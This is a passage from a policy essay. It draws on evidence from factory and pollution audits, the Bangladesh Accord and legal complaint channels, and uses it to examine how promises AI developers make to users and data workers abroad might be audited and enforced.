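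Toffel and colleagues also found about one fewer violation per audit for each standard deviation increase in the buyer's home country's score on a measure of socially conscious attitudes. Nearly all the buyers were in the United States, Germany or Canada, which differ in many other ways, so the finding gives only limited support to the hope that American or European opinion can improve conditions in Kenya.

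Audits reported fewer violations when the factory paid for them than when the buyer or an intermediary did. Auditors may have been lenient with the factories that hired them, or buyers may have paid for audits mainly at factories they already distrusted. An experiment in India offers much clearer evidence.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors had presumably made up their readings.

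Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for a two-year trial with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
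- A separate team repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest people taking the job.

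The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also doesn't show that honest audits are enough without a regulator. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, which gave owners a reason to care what the auditor wrote.

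The method would transfer to AI fairly easily. Developers would pay into a fund, an outside body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. It is harder to say who would punish a developer that failed.

### A binding contract in Bangladesh

Bangladesh's clothing industry found one answer after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Workers had reported cracks in the walls the day before but were told the building was safe. Within weeks, 43 foreign brands signed the Bangladesh Accord with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*.

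The Bangladesh Accord is a contract that requires brands to make their suppliers fix fire, electrical and structural hazards, and to ensure that the suppliers can afford the repairs. If a brand doesn't comply, the unions can take it to arbitration. They did this to two brands in 2016, alleging that both had let factories delay repairs and had not ensured that the factories could pay for them. Both brands settled before a ruling, about 15 to 17 months after the unions filed. The settlements totalled more than $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

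One of the brands agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers, according to Just Style's *Settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The repair money is at most about $13,000 per factory, which is not much for a multinational. But workers' representatives obtained it without relying on a Bangladeshi inspector or court.

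The programme has lasted and grown. In September 2026 the Bangladesh agreement covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. A record 300 brands and retailers had signed the Accord across all countries, as Lawler (2026) reported in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*. Anyone can look up a factory's inspection reports and see how many of its problems it has fixed.

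The International Accord also separates the repairs factories report from those inspectors have verified. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 safety problems that inspectors had found by the end of June. Factories reported fixing 88% of them, and inspectors had verified repairs for 81%, so roughly 11,000 reported repairs had not been verified. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their own commitments.

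The Accord also has weaknesses. In 2020, a local council whose board includes factory owners took over inspections. After a fire at one factory, The Daily Star found that the factory had not finished installing required safety equipment, and that repairs the factory had reported as complete had been waiting for verification since 2019. Factory owners have challenged the Accord in court, and some brands have left. The current agreement runs only until the end of 2026.

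The repair rates can't show how much safer the Accord made factories than they would otherwise have been, because there is no comparison group. A later experiment with a comparison group, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), involved 29 foreign clothing buyers that agreed to make their suppliers follow a Bangladeshi law requiring factories to have safety committees that included workers. Enforcement improved compliance, safety and workers' say in how the factory was run, without reducing wages, employment or productivity. But badly managed factories didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Outside pressure seems to work best on organisations that are already capable of complying.

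The closest parallel in AI is data work, where OpenAI and Meta correspond to the brands and contractors such as Sama to the factories. A similar agreement could set pay and counselling standards, apply them to every contractor and let a workers' union take the developer to arbitration.

An agreement to protect users would be harder to arrange because users rarely belong to an organisation that could sign for them, though consumer or digital rights groups might do so. The brands also signed under enormous public pressure after a disaster, whereas developers have little reason to accept a binding contract that nobody is demanding.

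### Where could a complaint go?

These industries suggest that, to enforce AI promises, somebody independent needs to find out what the company did, and the company needs to lose something if it broke its word. It also helps if the people affected can start a case themselves. The table compares the main options on these points.

| Channel | Who can start it | Evidence needed | Possible penalty | Has it reached conduct abroad? |
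|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); anyone can send it a complaint | A misleading claim that mattered to consumers | An order to stop; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order | In fraud cases; apparently never over AI safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A breach of the developer's own framework, or a seriously false statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation | No known case |
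| French duty of vigilance law | Unions, charities and others with a legal interest | An inadequate plan to prevent serious harm, or a failure to carry it out | Court orders, daily penalties, damages | In other industries |
| EU due diligence directive | National authorities; anyone can raise a concern | A failure to find and address harm in the company's operations or supply chain | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Not before 2029 |
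| Local courts | People harmed and, in some countries, public bodies | Harm, and the company's responsibility for it | Damages or orders | Preliminary rulings in Kenya |
| OECD complaints | Anyone with a legitimate interest | A plausible account of how the company broke the guidelines | None; mediation and a public statement | Yes, including over surveillance software |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member governments | Test results | None | Joint tests in several languages |
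| Independent auditors | Usually the company | Internal records, or access to the model | A bad report | No known audit comparing countries |
| Public purchasing | Any government that buys AI | Failure to meet the contract | Lost payments or a lost contract | No known case over unequal safeguards |
| Regional pooling | Governments that agree to share staff and tests | Whatever their laws or contracts require | The same penalties each country already has | For medicines, but apparently not for AI |

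A person in Ghana can file an OECD complaint, but the process can't penalize the company. She can't start a case under SB 53, which does allow penalties. Courts come closest to letting her start a case that could end in a penalty, though they are slow and expensive.

### False claims under American law

Most large developers are American, so the Federal Trade Commission is an obvious place to complain. It can act against deceptive claims by almost any business. Since 2006 its powers have explicitly covered deception that harms only people abroad, as long as important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. A developer that wrote a false safety claim in San Francisco would probably meet that condition even if everyone it misled was in Nigeria.

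The larger difficulty is finding a false claim. No developer has promised equal protection in every country, so weaker protection in one country doesn't necessarily break a promise. If a company says that its app blocks sexual images of real people, and testers show that the block works in Dublin but not in Accra, there could be a strong case against the company. If it had said only that it "works to reduce" such images, the same test would prove very little.

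Stricter enforcement of promises could encourage companies to make vaguer ones. A law that requires specific statements, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks, partly prevents this. But SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks and only the attorney general can enforce it, so a scam victim in Lagos could not use it.

Enforcement also depends on who is in office, and people abroad have no vote on that. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing company, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

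The main advantage of a home-country authority is that it can demand internal records, as California did with subpoenas when it investigated OpenAI.

### What is left of Europe's due diligence law?

Due diligence laws require large companies to look for harm in their operations and supply chains and to address it. The EU adopted a directive of this kind in 2024, and IndustriALL credits the Accord with helping to inspire it. In December 2025, lawmakers agreed to cut it back. It will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU.

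The changes also removed a common EU rule on when victims can sue for damages, so their right to sue will depend on each country's law. The directive will probably cover the largest American technology companies, and it should also cover the data workers who supply them. It is less certain to cover harm to users, because it mostly concerns how a company makes and distributes its products, not how customers use them.

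A 2017 French law could help some data workers. It requires very large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, including those abroad. Unions and charities can take a company to court if its plan is inadequate. Majorel, which took over Meta's moderation work from Sama, has belonged to the French company Teleperformance since 2023. Its African moderators may therefore have recourse to French courts that Sama's moderators lacked, but only against Teleperformance, not Meta.

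### Local courts and complaints to the OECD

Local courts can hear claims against foreign technology companies under older laws, as the Kenyan cases against Meta and the Dutch case against Grok show. Courts can also order a company to produce documents, which helps victims because they rarely have the evidence they need at the start.

Collecting damages can be difficult if the company has no local assets. California courts will generally enforce a foreign court's final award of money if the proceedings were fair and the court had jurisdiction, but the state law that allows this excludes fines and other penalties. A Kenyan moderator who won damages from Meta could therefore ask a California court to enforce the award, but a Kenyan authority could not use the same law to collect a fine. In this respect, a private lawsuit may be more powerful than a local regulator.

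Complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are much cheaper. About 50 governments, including the US government, have each agreed to maintain an office that receives them. These offices can offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they can't order compensation or force a company to take part.

In 2013 campaigners complained to the British office that handles complaints under the OECD guidelines for multinational companies. They said Gamma International, a British company, had supplied spyware that was used against activists in Bahrain. The office could not confirm that Gamma had supplied it to Bahrain, but found that the company lacked the human rights policies and checks that the guidelines expect. A complaint about AI might similarly lead to a finding about the developer's procedures but not about who was harmed.

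A public finding could still be useful because it gives reporters, investors and government buyers stronger evidence than a campaign group's accusation. The research on supplier factories suggests that publicity matters, though it measured local press freedom rather than the effect of complaints.

### Institutes, auditors and buyers

Kenya is the only African country among the ten founding members (counting the EU as one) of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members have tested models together in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Membership gives Kenya access to methods and expertise that would be expensive to develop alone.

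Kenya's membership in the international network of AI safety institutes doesn't give it access to OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models. Those companies deal mainly with the American and British institutes, and the network can't force them to do more. Kenya could ask the British institute to add Swahili tests to its work with developers, though the institute could refuse. If developers fixed the problems those tests found, Swahili speakers in Tanzania would benefit too.

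Independent auditors have a similar limitation. The Gujarat trial shows how to get auditors to report more honestly, but a developer with nothing to lose can ignore an honest report. A government that buys AI can penalize a developer for doing so.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a chatbot for its clinics. Its contract can require safety tests in Swahili and Somali by an auditor the ministry chooses, a report within three days of any serious incident, and a local representative who can accept legal papers. The contract can also let the ministry hold back part of the payment until the company delivers. None of this requires an AI law, but the ministry would need staff who understand the test results, and it would have to be willing to walk away from the deal.

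The contract would cover only the product the ministry buys. A Kenyan using the free version of ChatGPT at home would benefit only if the company improved the model or filter that both versions use. The ministry would also have less power if it accepted the chatbot as a gift, since it would have no payment to withhold.

Neighbouring countries could strengthen their position by buying and testing AI systems together. Medicines regulators in southern Africa have done something like this since 2013. They assess applications for new medicines jointly, which lets a small regulator draw on its neighbours' chemists, and then each country makes its own decision.

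This arrangement suits languages spoken in several countries. If a thorough safety test in Swahili costs $200,000, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo could each pay $50,000 and share the results. A developer would also find it harder to ignore four governments than one. But pooling gives the countries no new legal powers, so each would still need a contract or an existing law to act on what the testers found.

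### What could go wrong with enforcement from abroad?

An official in Sacramento or Brussels answers to people there. California's law focuses on catastrophes, while a family in Accra may be more worried about mobile money scams. A foreign authority might also enforce its own country's views on speech, sex or religion, or put its own country's security first, as the US government did with its June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models.

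Boudreau's experiment, in which foreign buyers enforced a Bangladeshi rule, suggests that this problem can be reduced by having outsiders enforce local standards. AI developers could similarly agree to let foreign auditors or courts hold them to standards chosen by a Kenyan ministry or users' group. This works less well where the local government is the threat, as in Myanmar. In such cases, enforcement from abroad may be the only kind that protects people, even if nobody consulted them about it.

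Costly demands could also keep useful products out of poor countries. At the same $200,000 price for a safety test, a developer that earns $20 million a year in a market would probably pay, but one that earns $300,000 might leave or never translate its product. Boudreau found no loss of jobs or wages, but she studied buyers that had already committed to enforcing the law, so her results don't show whether stricter rules would have discouraged new buyers from coming.

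A delay can do harm even if the developer stays. Suppose a health chatbot would give useful advice to 10,000 people a month and dangerous advice to 20. Waiting three months for a test that halves the dangerous answers would mean 30,000 fewer useful answers, but it would also prevent 60 dangerous ones during the wait and 10 a month after that. The right choice depends on how serious the dangerous answers are and whether people have anyone else to ask. People in a district without a doctor might reasonably accept more risk than people in Dublin would, which is a good reason to let people in the district take part in the decision.

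Some requirements don't delay a launch, because a company can publish its test results by language, report incidents and name a local contact while people are already using the product. For many everyday risks, a government could allow the launch and withhold some of the payment until the tests are finished. But for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the tests should come before release.
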